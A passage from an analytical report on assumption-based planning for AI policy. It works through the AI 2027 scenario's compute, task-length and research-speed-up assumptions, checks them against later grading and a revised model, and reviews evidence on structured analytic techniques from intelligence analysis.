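Compute thresholds still have an advantage over capability tests, which can't be run until a model exists. A developer can estimate the compute for a training run before it begins, and so knows in advance which duties will apply. It is probably better to keep the threshold as an early filter and add a power to designate exceptions than to abandon it.

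### When a hedge weakens a shaping action

Dewar and colleagues warn that a visible hedge can cause the failure it was meant to prepare for. Their example is a person who meets a wild animal. Standing still and looking fierce is a shaping action, because it may prevent an attack. Backing away is a hedge, because it gives the person a head start if the animal attacks, but it may also provoke the attack.

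The agency could make the same mistake. Suppose it is trying to persuade AI companies to spend heavily on protecting their model weights, and then announces a large programme that assumes open-weight models will soon be as dangerous as the companies' own. The companies might conclude that even the government thinks the protection is pointless.

In such cases, Dewar and colleagues suggest preparing the hedge in complete secrecy or waiting until signposts show that the shaping action is failing. Waiting is safe only if the hedge can be prepared quickly. Secrecy is difficult for a public agency that must ask a legislature for money, so it may do better to choose a hedge that sends a less discouraging message. For example, replacing old hospital software protects against many kinds of attack, and the agency could justify it without making predictions about open-weight models.

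Some visible hedges can support shaping. Lifland's plan is to pause AI research and negotiate with China. If China refuses a deal, research would resume as slowly as possible without losing the race. Announcing that fallback might make China doubt that the pause is sincere, but it might also persuade China that refusing would gain it nothing. The team should discuss which effect is likely to be stronger before it publishes anything.

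### Which actions depend on a timeline

Sarma and colleagues distinguish investments that are useful in every scenario from strategies that make sense only if AI arrives early or late. They say the investments governments should make in any case include technical expertise, the ability to evaluate AI systems, ways of tracking trends, and forums for international coordination. They expect these to keep their value even if a new paradigm replaces current methods, because none depends on a particular technical design. Governments that impose strict safety requirements in the near term are assuming that advanced AI is close, while those that wait to see how the labour market changes are assuming that they have plenty of time.

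A team can apply this distinction by checking each hedge against every world in which an assumption fails. The table does this for four actions the agency might take, using illustrative judgments.

| Action | Open-weight models catch up | Financing collapses | A new kind of system takes the lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Train staff to evaluate unfamiliar systems | Useful | Useful | Useful |
| Replace old hospital software | Essential | Useful | Useful |
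| Get permission to hire and rent chips quickly | Useful | Essential | Useful |
| Buy a large stock of tests for language models | Useful | Less urgent | Mostly wasted |

The agency could start the first three without settling any argument about the future of AI. It should buy the language-model tests in smaller amounts and record the assumption they depend on, so that it knows to stop buying them if a signpost for a new paradigm appears.

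Sarma and colleagues also recommend different triggers for different kinds of policy. Security measures should begin when someone demonstrates a dangerous capability, because waiting for widespread use would be too late. Support for research and infrastructure should continue steadily, since stopping and starting is expensive. Help for workers can wait for measurable effects on jobs and wages, but a government needs years to build the systems that deliver it, so it has to start building them before that signpost appears.

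This reasoning can be overused, because a team can nearly always imagine an early failure and a slow response and conclude that it must act now. Sarma and colleagues describe the same problem with the argument that preparing too little is worse than preparing too much, which could justify almost any spending on precautions if taken to extremes. Money spent on an unlikely failure isn't available for present problems, and badly designed rules can favour large companies or hold back useful research in ways that are hard to measure. The warning-time test therefore identifies only the actions an organisation should consider now. The organisation still has to weigh each action's expense and side effects against how much harm it would prevent and how likely that harm is.

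## A full worked example: the assumptions of AI 2027

AI 2027 is a good worked example because it gives dates and quantities for nearly everything it describes. The AI Futures Project published the scenario in April 2025 and has since graded its predictions and rebuilt the model behind them. A team can therefore run the five steps as if it were still April 2025 and then check its work against later evidence.

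### The story and a decision that relies on it

In AI 2027, a fictional American company called OpenBrain focuses on building AI that speeds up AI research. By early 2026, its model Agent-1 makes algorithms improve 50 per cent faster than they would without AI. China steals the next model in February 2027. In March, Agent-3 becomes a "superhuman coder", which can do any coding task that the company's best engineer can, but much faster and more cheaply. By September, Agent-4 is better at AI research than any human. In one of the two endings, AI becomes superintelligent in December, which means it is much better than the best human at every cognitive task.

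The forecasters considered 2027 the single most likely year, but their medians were somewhat later. Eli Lifland, who co-wrote the scenario, had a median of 2030 for the superhuman coder. Anyone who schedules work by the scenario's dates is therefore planning for events that its writers thought would probably come later.

Suppose that in April 2025 a national agency that tests AI models uses the scenario to set its schedule. It needs about 20 months to build a team that can evaluate the most advanced models, so it decides to start at once and finish by the end of 2026. If it waited for the superhuman coder to appear, the team would not be ready in time, because superintelligence arrives only nine months later in the scenario. If the superhuman coder, or the step from there to superintelligence, were delayed by at least a year, the agency could build the team more slowly and cheaply. It therefore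 counts an assumption as load-bearing if its failure would cause such a delay. Its planning horizon is the end of 2030.

The story also suggests that the agency needs access to models used only inside the company. OpenBrain has promised to share models with Britain's AI safety institute before deployment, but it counts only external release as deployment, so the institute learns nothing about models that the company keeps for its own research.

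### Step 1: ten technical assumptions

Three supplements contain most of the numbers. *Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025) covers chips, training runs and money. *Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025) estimates when the superhuman coder will arrive. *Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025) estimates how long it will take to get from the superhuman coder to superintelligence.

| Assumption | Numbers | Class | Stated? |
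|---|---|---|---|
| The world's AI compute grows 2.25-fold a year | 10 million H100-equivalents in March 2025, 100 million in December 2027 | Compute | Stated |
| The leading company's share of it rises | 5% at the end of 2024, 20% at the end of 2027 | Compute | Stated |
| Training runs keep growing | 10²⁷ FLOP by May 2025, 4 × 10²⁷ by February 2026, 2 × 10²⁸ by March 2027 | Compute | Stated |
| The leading company's revenue roughly triples each year | $4 billion in 2024, $14 billion in 2025, $45 billion in 2026, $140 billion in 2027 | Cost | Stated |
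| The tasks that agents can do get longer at an accelerating rate | 15 minutes in March 2025 at 80% success; doubles in 4.5 months, then 10% faster each time | Paradigm | Stated |
| Some finite task length is enough for a superhuman coder | 10 years (Lifland) or 1.5 months (Jurkovic) | Paradigm | Stated |
| AI greatly speeds up research on algorithms before it has automated coding | 1.5 times in early 2026, 3 times in January 2027, 4 times in March 2027 | Paradigm | Stated |
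| Better algorithms do not get harder to find on the way to the superhuman coder | No allowance made | Paradigm | Unstated |
| Compute for experiments does not hold back research before then | No allowance made | Compute | Unstated |
| AI that codes well soon learns to direct research | Five months from superhuman coder to superhuman researcher | Paradigm | Stated |

The two unstated assumptions are in the timelines model. The AI Futures Project later wrote that it had not realised it was making the assumption about algorithms, so that assumption is unrecognized in the 1993 report's sense. Yet a careful reader could have found both in April 2025 by comparing the timelines model with the other documents, which describe two effects that it omits. In the scenario, faster research is expected to meet diminishing returns soon, and the takeoff supplement contains an attempt to allow for them. OpenBrain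 is also short of compute for experiments throughout 2027 in the scenario.

A smaller conflict concerns OpenBrain's 2026 revenue, which is $35 billion in the scenario but $45 billion according to Dean. The team should check which figure the story uses before setting a signpost.

In other respects, the documents pass the checks from step 1 well. Dean divides the leading company's compute between uses, so the same chips aren't counted twice. At the end of 2027, training takes 20 per cent, experiments take 35 per cent and running the automated researchers takes only 6 per cent. Dean also forecasts that post-training will overtake pre-training in 2026, and so avoids the assumption about larger pre-training runs that proved wrong in many earlier forecasts.

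Lifland and Jurkovic openly exclude large catastrophes, slowdowns imposed by governments or companies, and serious supply chain disruptions. The agency has to consider them because its schedule must work in the real world. In the scenario, the Taiwanese company TSMC still makes more than 80 per cent of America's AI chips in August 2027, so a blockade of Taiwan belongs on the list of events that could break the assumption about total compute.

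### Step 2, as a team could have done it in April 2025

The timelines supplement gives enough detail to test the assumption about task lengths. If every doubling takes 4.5 months, n doublings take 4.5n months. If each takes 10 per cent less time than the one before, n doublings take

4.5 · (1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + … + 0.9^(n−1)) = 45 · (1 − 0.9^n) months

The second total can never exceed 45 months, so on the accelerating path, agents would be able to do tasks of any length by December 2028. The table applies both formulas, counting a working year as 2,000 hours.

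| Task length that is enough | Doublings from 15 minutes | Date at a constant pace | Date at an accelerating pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 months | 10.0 | December 2028 | August 2027 |
| 10 years | 16.3 | April 2031 | April 2028 |

Losing the acceleration would cause a delay of three years with Lifland's requirement of 10 years, or 16 months with Jurkovic's. The assumption is load-bearing in both cases. It is also vulnerable by the forecasters' own estimates, since Lifland gave acceleration a 45 per cent chance and Jurkovic gave it 40 per cent.

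The required task length also matters less if the pace accelerates. Requiring 10 years instead of 1.5 months delays the date by 28 months at a constant pace, but by only eight months at an accelerating pace, which is too little to change the agency's schedule.

None of these dates includes AI's help with research. Lifland's full model includes it and predicts a superhuman coder in January 2027 with acceleration and in September 2028 without acceleration, 15 and 31 months earlier than the table's dates for a 10-year requirement. The model's other adjustments together make the date slightly later, so AI's help with research must account for at least the whole difference, which makes it a load-bearing assumption too.

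The speed-up matters even more after the superhuman coder arrives. Kokotajlo and Lifland's median estimates were that people without AI would need about 4 years to reach a superhuman researcher, 19 more to reach one vastly better than any human, and 95 more to reach superintelligence. These add up to 118 years, though summing medians is only a rough guide. In the scenario, this work takes nine months because the speed-up rises from 5-fold to 2,000-fold. If it stayed at 5-fold, the same work would take almost 24 years. The supplement's 80 per cent interval for superintelligence is correspondingly wide, running from June 2027 to after 2100 if the superhuman coder arrives in March 2027.

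Kokotajlo and Lifland also estimated a 30 per cent chance that getting from coding to directing research would need new scientific ideas. They thought people alone would take about five years to find them, or about one year with a fivefold speed-up. That just meets the agency's threshold.

Revenue alone matters less. In Dean's figures, the leading company's revenue exceeds its compute costs from 2026 onwards. If revenue only doubled each year after 2025, it would reach $56 billion in 2027, when compute would cost $100 billion. The company would need the other $44 billion from investors, and the story would be delayed only if they refused. So the event to watch for is a refusal by investors, and disappointing revenue would be an early warning of it.

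### The negation test with the later model

In December 2025, the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) replaced the earlier timelines model. With Lifland's median inputs, it forecast a superhuman coder in December 2031, about 3 to 5 years later than the old model did. The project broke down the five-year difference by cause, which amounts to a negation test by the people who made the assumptions.

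| What the new model changed | Delay |
|---|---|
| AI helps research less before it has automated coding, and better algorithms get harder to find | About 2 years |
| Compute and the number of researchers grow more slowly | About 1 year |
| Experiments need compute, which is limited | About 1 year |
| Revised estimates, mostly about task lengths | About 1 year |

All four rows meet the agency's threshold. The two unstated assumptions contributed to rows that make up three of the five years, so a team that tested only the assumptions stated in the supplements would have missed much of that total. The split between rows is approximate because the effect of one change can depend on which others the modellers have already made.

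Part of the two-year row came from a programming error. The old model was supposed to estimate how the research speed-up would grow between 2025 and the arrival of the superhuman coder. In one example, where the speed-up started at 1.1 and ended at 8.5, the halfway value should have been 1.87, but the code gave 3.06. In one version of the model, the error made the median about nine months earlier. A team could have found it only by checking the code, which was public.

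The AI Futures Project says that better modelling moved its forecast more than new evidence did. This complicates step 3, because a signpost ordinarily shows a change in the world. Here the world had changed little, but the forecasters had found mistakes in their reasoning. An agency that relies on a model should therefore watch for revisions to it as well as for events. It would have seen one such revision in May 2025, when Lifland responded to feedback by moving the medians of his two models from 2027 to 2029 and from 2028 to 2030.

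How much load an assumption bears can also depend on the model. Removing the acceleration in task lengths delayed the superhuman coder by 20 months in the old model. In the new one, with Kokotajlo's inputs, it delays the full automation of coding by five years, to 2034. But if task lengths keep doubling every four months or so, as they had recently, the new model gives 2030 even without acceleration. The agency should therefore track both the current doubling time and whether it is shrinking.

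### Criticisms and replies

The timelines supplement contained some of the most detailed disagreement. One of its methods started from an AI system that had mastered a benchmark of research tasks and estimated how long each remaining gap to real work would take to close. Lifland and Jurkovic also asked professional forecasters at a company called FutureSearch for their estimates. At the 2024 pace of progress, the median estimates for the gaps add up to about 43 months for Lifland, 33 for Jurkovic and 75 for FutureSearch.

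The FutureSearch forecasters expected the gap in task length to take 13 months to cross, less than Lifland's 18. But they allowed 18 months for agents to learn to work without ready-made tests of their results, where Lifland allowed 6 and Jurkovic 3. They also added 15 months for unknown difficulties, compared with Lifland's 5.5. Their overall median for the superhuman coder was 2033.

A critic in *Comments on AI 2027* objected to the whole approach because people tend to discover new gaps once AI has closed the ones they listed. The reply was that the approach does resemble past mistakes, such as the belief that a machine would need general intelligence to play chess, but that with earlier benchmarks it was usually clearer in advance that solving them would fall far short of general intelligence. The problem remains, because nobody can estimate the size of a gap that nobody has noticed.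 FutureSearch at least tried to account for such gaps with its allowance for unknown difficulties.

The same critic called the forecast for after 2028 implausible because it assumed that compute and algorithms would keep improving exponentially at half their earlier rate. The successor model partly addressed this criticism by assuming slower growth in compute and staff.

Another dispute is whether a shortage of compute would prevent a sudden acceleration. Scott Alexander, who rewrote the scenario for general readers, answers in Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027* that smarter researchers can use the same compute more efficiently, and that about half of the progress since 2020 came from better algorithms. But the experiments by Gundlach and colleagues suggest that much of the gain from better algorithms depends on growing compute.

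The December model gives a more cautious forecast of whether AI could keep accelerating research purely by getting better at choosing and interpreting experiments. In the April 2025 model, each doubling of research speed took about 0.7 times as long as the one before. In the new model's median case, each takes 20 per cent longer than the last. The doublings still get faster in 38 per cent of its simulations, so the explosive final part of the scenario is now a substantial minority outcome rather than the central case.

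In 2026 the newsletter Second Thoughts asked whether full automation of AI research would follow from good coding or would also need "softer" skills. Lifland replied that everyone agrees other skills are necessary. He said the disagreement is over whether automated coding would quickly produce those other skills, or whether the skills learned in coding would carry over. The dispute therefore centres on the last of the ten assumptions in the table, on which the record to date provides little evidence.

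### Forecast and outcome

The AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026) compared the scenario with events up to the end of 2025, and the project updated its grades in August 2026. The table adds estimates from other sources that are relevant to the ten assumptions.

| Assumption | Forecast | Outcome | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total compute | 18 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025 | Estimates from 15 to 20 million | On pace |
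| Leading company's compute | About 1.6 million at that date | 1.7 million | On pace |
| Largest training run | 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP by February 2026 | 5 × 10²⁶ is the largest known | Behind |
| Leading company's annualised revenue | $18 billion at the end of 2025, $55 billion at the end of 2026 | About $20 billion at the end of 2025, and still ahead of the forecast in 2026 | Ahead |
| Growth in task lengths | The old model's central path | 1.04 times the predicted pace in 2025 | On pace |
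| AI's speed-up of research | 1.9 times by the end of 2026 | At the end of 2025, about where the forecasters had thought it was in early 2025 | Behind |
| From coding to directing research | August 2027 | Not yet due | Open |

The estimates of total compute differ partly because they count different things. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026) reported the lower figure in January. The higher figure is Epoch AI's later estimate of all the chips sold. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don’t use most AI compute*, the world's stock tripled during 2025, while Dean had expected it to roughly double from a larger starting figure. The forecast of 1.6 million for the leading company is 9 per cent of Dean's world total, and the outcome is Epoch AI's estimate for OpenAI.

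The most informative wrong prediction was the size of the largest training run. The largest known run in early 2026 was only an eighth of the predicted size, yet the length of tasks that agents could do was growing at about the expected rate. Developers had found other uses for their compute, including reinforcement learning and many smaller runs. So the assumption about the largest run was much less load-bearing than the one about total compute. The evidence is uncertain, because companies rarely disclose how much compute they use for training. AI Futures Project staff thought that no company had trained a model with substantially more compute than GPT-4.5, released in February 2025, but they could not rule it out.

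The result for task lengths depends on which curve one uses. The 1.04 figure compares progress with a central path from the original model. The graph published with the scenario showed a steeper curve because of an error, and progress was 0.66 times as fast as that curve. The agency should have saved the model's numbers in April 2025 so that it could later tell whether a gap between the graph and actual progress came from slower progress or from an error in the graph.

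Research speed-up is the hardest item to grade because nobody measures it directly. After the scenario appeared, METR published a trial in which experienced programmers took longer on their tasks when they could use AI tools from early 2025. The forecasters concluded that they had overestimated the speed-up at the start of the scenario, although the AI Futures Project says there was significant progress from that lower level during 2025.

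Staff surveys suggest much faster progress. Anthropic's employees reported a coding speed-up of 1.25 times in September 2025 and 4 times in April 2026, although the two surveys used different methods to select and average answers. People may overestimate how much AI helps them, and faster coding speeds up research by a smaller factor because experiments still take time to run. The surveys are therefore better evidence that the speed-up increased than of how much it increased.

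There is only an early hint that AI systems can move from coding to directing research. The AI Futures Project cites preliminary results from P-Zero Research, a new organisation, in which Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 matched expert humans at judging which research would work. The test used tasks with checkable answers, so it doesn't show whether the skill extends to research whose value takes years to become clear.

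Some errors affect what the agency should build more than when it should build it. The scenario put OpenBrain 3 to 9 months ahead of its rivals, but by early 2026 the leading American companies were within about two months of each other. The agency would therefore need enough staff to evaluate several companies' models at once. Companies also released their best models sooner than in the scenario. One reader put the gap between internal and public models at about a month, and Kokotajlo agreed with the point. If that continues, the agency can learn more from public models than it could in the scenario, though it still gets little time before release.

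### What the single figure hides

In February 2026, the AI Futures Project concluded from its grades that progress was running at about 65 per cent of the scenario's pace. To get this figure, it averaged the grades within categories such as compute and revenue, then combined the categories. Treating each prediction separately gave a mean of 75 per cent and a median of 84, because 7 of the 15 predictions were about compute, where progress was mostly on schedule. The project preferred the category average because it considered capability a better guide to timing than the supply of chips.

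To turn a pace into a date, the project stretched the time between April 2025 and the start of 2027, when the scenario's rapid takeoff begins. If p is the pace, the new date is

2025.25 + 1.75 / p

Applying this formula to the separate grades shows how much they disagree.

| Grade | Pace | Implied start of the takeoff |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 116% | October 2026 |
| Task lengths, model's central path | 104% | December 2026 |
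| Task lengths, published graph | 66% | November 2027 |
| All categories together | 65% | December 2027 |
| Value of the leading company | 44% | March 2029 |
| Research speed-up | 17% | Mid-2035 |

The revenue figure of 116 per cent is calculated from two figures in Comments on Second Thoughts: 80 per cent for revenue and company value together, and 44 per cent for company value alone.

Taking the date of 2035 literally would be a mistake, because the 17 per cent grade makes a wrong starting point look like very slow growth. Kokotajlo points out that the speed-up rose about as steeply as expected, but from a lower starting point. Second Thoughts still has a fair complaint, because the overall figure gives little weight to the speed-up, the most important part of the story. An agency could read "65 per cent" and conclude that everything was about a third slower than predicted, when revenue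 was ahead of schedule and the speed-up had barely reached the starting level that the scenario assumed.

The August 2026 update put the pace at 70 to 90 per cent, depending on which measures were used and how they were averaged, and took 75 per cent as its working figure. At that pace, coding would be fully automated in mid-2027. The rise from 65 to 75 per cent doesn't necessarily mean that progress sped up, because the AI Futures Project had changed what it counted. It dropped the benchmark predictions for mid-2025, which had done badly. On SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing software faults, the scenario had predicted a rise from 72 to 85 per cent, but the best model reached only 74.5. The project also dropped some compute predictions whose dates had passed and split the research speed-up into public and internal estimates.

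Revenue stayed ahead of the scenario, and company value caught up with it during the spring. The largest shortfall was now in public salience, a survey measure of how much attention people pay to AI. In the discussion of *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo accepted that this category perhaps didn't belong in the calculation, since public attention doesn't affect how fast AI improves. Removing it would have raised the overall pace and made the implied date earlier.

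AI 2027 explains that its forecasts through 2026 mostly extend existing trends, while its forecasts for 2027 depend on AI accelerating its own development. Good grades on chips and revenue in 2025 and 2026 are therefore evidence for the earlier forecasts, but only weak evidence for the 2027 ones.

The August update also offered a more direct way to estimate when coding will be automated. It assumes that the benefit from AI, measured as the coding speed-up minus 1, doubles at a steady rate. If the speed-up is now u, the level needed is U, and the benefit doubles every d months, the wait is

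d · log₂((U − 1) / (u − 1))

Kokotajlo estimated a current speed-up of 2, a doubling time of 5 months and a required speed-up of 20, which give a wait of 21 months, until about May 2028. If the current speed-up is only 1.2, near the top of METR's later measurements, the wait is 33 months. Measuring the current speed-up better could therefore move the date by a year, which is enough to matter to the agency.

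One reader objected that even an enormous speed-up for human programmers wouldn't show that AI can work without them. The formula does assume that the speed-up and this ability go together. Kokotajlo is somewhat reassured that methods based on speed-up, revenue and task length gave similar dates. But the same few people chose the inputs for all three, and they acknowledge they may have been unconsciously biased towards their existing views. The agreement is therefore weaker evidence than it would be from independent forecasters.

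### Steps 3 to 5: the completed table

The four assumptions that matter most to the agency concern task lengths, the research speed-up, compute for experiments, and the move from coding to directing research. The agency would welcome the failure of any of them, because each failure would give it more time. Its shaping actions are therefore meant to slow the events in the scenario. It has little power to do this alone and would mostly have to persuade developers and ministers.

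Task lengths could become a useful signpost by the end of 2026, when the formulas predict time horizons of about 6 hours under constant growth and 16 hours under accelerating growth. At the end of 2025, they predict 60 and 65 minutes, a difference too small to measure reliably. The agency would already have finished building its team by the end of 2026, so this signpost could help it decide whether to expand the team but not whether to build one.

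To find hedging actions, the agency could describe a world in which AI speeds up research much less than the story says:

*In December 2028, AI agents write nearly all the code at the leading companies, but people still choose the experiments and wait weeks for chips to run them. The agency's evaluators have been ready for two years. Many of their tests are out of date, AI companies have hired several of their best people, and the finance ministry wants to halve their budget.*

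One response is to keep a small permanent group and enlarge it quickly when necessary. This works only if the agency has already taken the hedging actions of hiring some specialists on short contracts and agreeing with universities on how to call others in. The agency can decide later which tests to retire.

Whichever assumption fails, it is worth agreeing with each developer that "deployment" includes use inside the company. This requires little effort, and AI 2027 depicts what happens without such an agreement.

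A team could have written every column of the table except the last in April 2025. The thresholds are proposals for this example.

| Assumption | Signpost | Shaping action | Hedging action | Added with hindsight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task lengths grow at an accelerating rate | METR's 80% time horizon is below 16 hours at the end of 2026 | Ask developers not to train agents on tasks longer than outsiders can test | Buy tests in yearly batches | Very long tasks are expensive to measure, so track the coding speed-up too |
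| AI greatly speeds up research before it has automated coding | By early 2026, controlled trials find a speed-up below 1.25 times | Press for a compulsory wait before a new model helps to build the next | Hire some evaluators on two-year contracts | Compare trials with staff surveys, and watch for revisions to the forecasters' model |
| Compute for experiments does not hold back research | The leading company has under 1 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025 | Advise ministers to require a safety review before the largest data centres get power | Rent chips for testing instead of buying them | Ask developers how much compute goes to experiments |
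| AI that codes well soon learns to direct research | Coding scores rise for a year while scores for choosing experiments do not | Ask developers to keep people in charge of research plans | Train evaluators to test judgement as well as code | Include research problems without checkable answers |

The speed-up signpost would have appeared during 2025, when METR published its trial. The compute signpost would not have appeared, because OpenAI had 1.7 million H100-equivalents. Yet the successor model put the superhuman coder a year later because compute for experiments was limited. The compute signpost would have missed this because it tracked only how much compute the company had, and the assumption was about whether that amount was enough.

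Suppose the agency had postponed its deadline to 2030 after seeing the METR trial and the December 2025 model. Eight months later, the same forecasters' grading would have implied full automation of coding in mid-2027, leaving the agency less than a year to complete a 20-month project. The agency should have asked how quickly it could speed up again before it relaxed its schedule. After the December forecast, it would have been safer to keep building the permanent group and postpone only the purchases and hiring that the agency could complete within a few months.

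## How well the method works and where it goes wrong

There is little evidence that assumption-based planning works, and its developers explained early on why more would be hard to get. In *Assumption-Based Planning*, Dewar and colleagues concede that nothing an organisation does in the short term can prove a planning method. Following one plan for years doesn't show whether the method works either, unless a competing plan runs alongside, because nobody can tell how the organisation would have fared without the method.

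The method's developers judged it a success by a fallback test, which was whether planners found it useful. The Army's doctrine and personnel staffs had used it, its equipment and intelligence staffs were studying it, and the Army was considering it for its long-range planning rules. The developers left open whether it would prove useful outside the Army.

This is a weak test because planners may like a method that gives a meeting a clear agenda or makes an earlier decision look careful, and because the people who reported this success had developed the method. The test is more useful for detecting failure, as in the trial on the Army's modernisation strategy.

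### What a real test would take

Suppose that half of all ordinary plans suffer an avoidable surprise, and that the method cuts this to 30 per cent. For an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5 per cent significance level, an experiment would need about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² · (0.5 · 0.5 + 0.3 · 0.7) / 0.2² ≈ 90

plans in each group. Few organisations have 180 comparable plans to experiment on, or the patience to wait decades for the results.

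AI scenarios would allow a quicker test because their assumptions can fail within months. An organiser could give 56 teams the same scenario and ask half of them to use the method. A year later, the organiser would score each team by the share of the failed assumptions it had listed. If team scores have a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, 28 teams per group would be enough to detect an average gain of 15 points. An old scenario such as AI 2027 would give results even sooner, but the participants would already know what had happened.

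RAND has also tried the method on the narrower problem of helping people who disagree to argue better. *Comparing Alternative U.S. Counterterrorism Strategies* (Lempert, Trujillo and colleagues, 2008) reports on two sets of workshops that tried to get contentious groups to debate those strategies more systematically. The researchers chose terrorism because strong emotions and deep uncertainty make it hard for both experts and ordinary citizens to judge a strategy. Arguments about AI have both features, so the question matters here too. Workshops like these can show whether people debate better, but not whether the assumptions they identified were the ones that later failed. Dewar co-wrote the study, so it was not an independent evaluation.

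### Evidence from close relatives

Dewar and colleagues surveyed the planning literature and found every element of their method there, but never in the same combination. Tests of similar techniques are therefore relevant, and most such tests come from intelligence analysis.

American intelligence agencies greatly increased their use of "structured analytic techniques" after misjudging whether Iraq had weapons of mass destruction. In one of these, the key assumptions check, analysts write down and question the assumptions that guide how they interpret evidence. This is similar to the first two steps of assumption-based planning. In another, the analysis of competing hypotheses, analysts list several explanations and look for evidence against each.

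Artner, Girven and Bruce interviewed managers, analysts and methods specialists in 2014 for *Assessing the Value of Structured Analytic Techniques in the U.S. Intelligence Community*. They found that none of the interviewees' agencies routinely measured whether the techniques improved analysis. The few earlier studies had produced mixed results. The table also includes a later experiment described in Mandel and Tetlock's *Correcting Judgment Correctives in National Security Intelligence* (2018).

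| Study | Technique | Result | Relevance to assumption-based planning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint Military Intelligence College, 2000 | Structured hypothesis testing | Much better accuracy in one experiment, little effect in the other | Structure can help, but not reliably |
| Mitre Corporation, 2004 | Analysis of competing hypotheses | Less confirmation bias, but only among people without a professional intelligence background | Specialists may gain less than newcomers |
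| Philip Tetlock's 2005 book | Developing scenarios | Less accurate predictions in two experiments | A warning about step 5 |
| Several academic studies | Devil's advocate | Did not always lead to real re-examination, and sometimes increased confidence in the favoured view | A token critic can make step 1 worse |
| Experiment described by Mandel and Tetlock | Analysis of competing hypotheses | Trained analysts gave less consistent probabilities than untrained colleagues | A warning about the probabilities in step 2 |

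Artner and colleagues then ran a pilot study on a small sample of publications from three intelligence bodies. The minority that used structured techniques covered a broader range of outcomes and implications than the rest. This is encouraging for assumption-based planning, which also aims for breadth. But many analysts said the techniques took too long for urgent work, so the papers that used them may have been broader because analysts had more time to write them. Analysts can also check assumptions without mentioning it in the finished text, so the pilot provides the least evidence about the technique closest to assumption-based planning.

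Mandel and Tetlock argue that the techniques spread because influential people endorsed them, and that acting on an idea because it seems good is a poor substitute for testing it. Richards Heuer, who developed the analysis of competing hypotheses, doubted that it needed an experiment. He wrote in 2010 that if a test didn't exactly match how agencies used the technique, he would be inclined to ignore the test and "stick with my common sense judgment". Dewar and colleagues used a test of usefulness that is open to an objection similar to Mandel and Tetlock's, but they were more candid about what it could prove.

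Another criticism is that the techniques may add noise, meaning random differences between people who judge the same material. In the analysis of competing hypotheses, analysts rate how consistent each piece of evidence is with each hypothesis, but they can interpret "consistent" in several ways. The usual table for these ratings has evidence in rows and hypotheses in columns, and an experiment reported in *Effects of task structure and confirmation bias in alternative hypotheses evaluation* suggests that the reverse may work better. Assumption-based planning leaves at least as much to judgment, including which changes to a plan are significant and which events are plausible.

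The premortem, in which a team imagines that its plan has failed and explains why, is also similar to step 5 but much quicker, because the team doesn't have to replan. A premortem may produce a long list of reasons or make people less confident in the plan, but neither result shows that the team has found the right weaknesses. To test that, someone would have to keep the lists and compare them with what later happened.

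### What carries over to AI scenarios

These studies suggest better ways to run the method, but they don't show whether it works for AI. Tetlock's result is a reason to collect probabilities before anyone writes about a world in which an assumption has failed. Heuer and his co-author Randolph Pherson replied that agencies use scenarios to outline possible futures, not to predict them. That is a fair defence of writing scenarios, but step 2 uses probabilities to rank assumptions, and people tend to rate an event as more likely when they can easily imagine it. The AI Futures Project gives the same warning about writing a detailed scenario.

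Splitting an event into parts can also distort probabilities. Suppose a team gives a 70 per cent chance that training compute keeps growing at its current rate. It then considers three possible main causes of a slowdown separately, and gives 20 per cent to a lack of money, 15 per cent to a lack of electricity and 10 per cent to a war over Taiwan. The four figures add up to 115 per cent, but they should total no more than 100 if a slowdown can have only one main cause. Dividing each by 1.15 gives 61, 17, 13 and 9 per cent. In the experiment that Mandel and Tetlock describe, accuracy improved substantially after analysts' probabilities were made consistent and then averaged across analysts, both of which an AI team can do in a spreadsheet.

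Noise is a reason to have two groups carry out step 1 separately. Comparing their lists also gives a rough estimate of what both missed, using a method that ecologists use to count animals. If one group finds A assumptions, the other finds B, and C appear on both lists, the estimated total is

N = A · B / C

If the two groups list 20 and 15 assumptions, and 10 appear on both lists, the estimated total N is 30. The groups have found 25 between them, so about 5 are probably missing. The true number missing is likely to be higher, because the formula assumes that the groups search independently, and two groups of AI researchers will overlook many of the same assumptions.

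Mandel and Tetlock also warn that telling people to beware of overconfidence can make them underconfident. Assumption-based planning could do this because it has planners look for ways that things could go wrong but never for reasons to trust the plan. Too much doubt can be a serious mistake in AI. The forecasters in the survey described in step 2, for example, greatly underestimated how fast AI companies' revenue would grow. The team should therefore also record the best evidence that each assumption will hold.

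### Assumptions too vague to fail

The most common fault in a finished list of assumptions is probably wording too vague for anyone to tell whether an assumption has failed. In 1951, an American intelligence estimate called a Soviet invasion of Yugoslavia that year a "serious possibility". Sherman Kent, a founder of modern intelligence analysis, asked his colleagues on the board responsible for such estimates what the phrase meant. Mandel and Tetlock report that their answers ranged from 20 to 80 per cent.

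"AI progress continues" has the same defect. A reviewer can expose it by writing two short accounts of 2028 and asking several people, separately, whether the assumption held in each. If they disagree, the team should rewrite the assumption as in step 1. Authors may object that a number gives a false impression of precision. They can avoid this by giving a range or by stating a strict and a loose version of the assumption.

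### A list of things the authors already doubted

A precise list of assumptions is still useless if it only repeats the scenario's caveats. In his 2002 book, Dewar aims to uncover crucial assumptions that people overlook because they are so familiar. To check whether the team found any, a reviewer can cross out every entry that the scenario already mentions as an uncertainty. If nothing is left, the team has probably summarised the scenario's stated doubts without testing the beliefs behind it.

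People may also know about an assumption but be afraid to challenge it. Dewar and colleagues write that the Army bureaucracy restricted the study of tank warfare in the 1920s, and that some officers kept studying it only through political skill. They think an explicit list of assumptions gives dissenters a legitimate way to make their case. Whether it does depends on who controls the list. Michael Fitzsimmons, who studied scenario planning in the Pentagon, found that the department's bureaucracy can undermine it, even though the basic idea is simple.

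An AI company's staff might find it similarly hard to write that their main research programme could fail. Outside participants and anonymous entries would help. The team should also record each assumption that a manager removes, and why.

### Signposts nobody watches

A reviewer can find signposts that nobody is monitoring by asking the team for the latest reading of each one and noting which readings the team has to look up.

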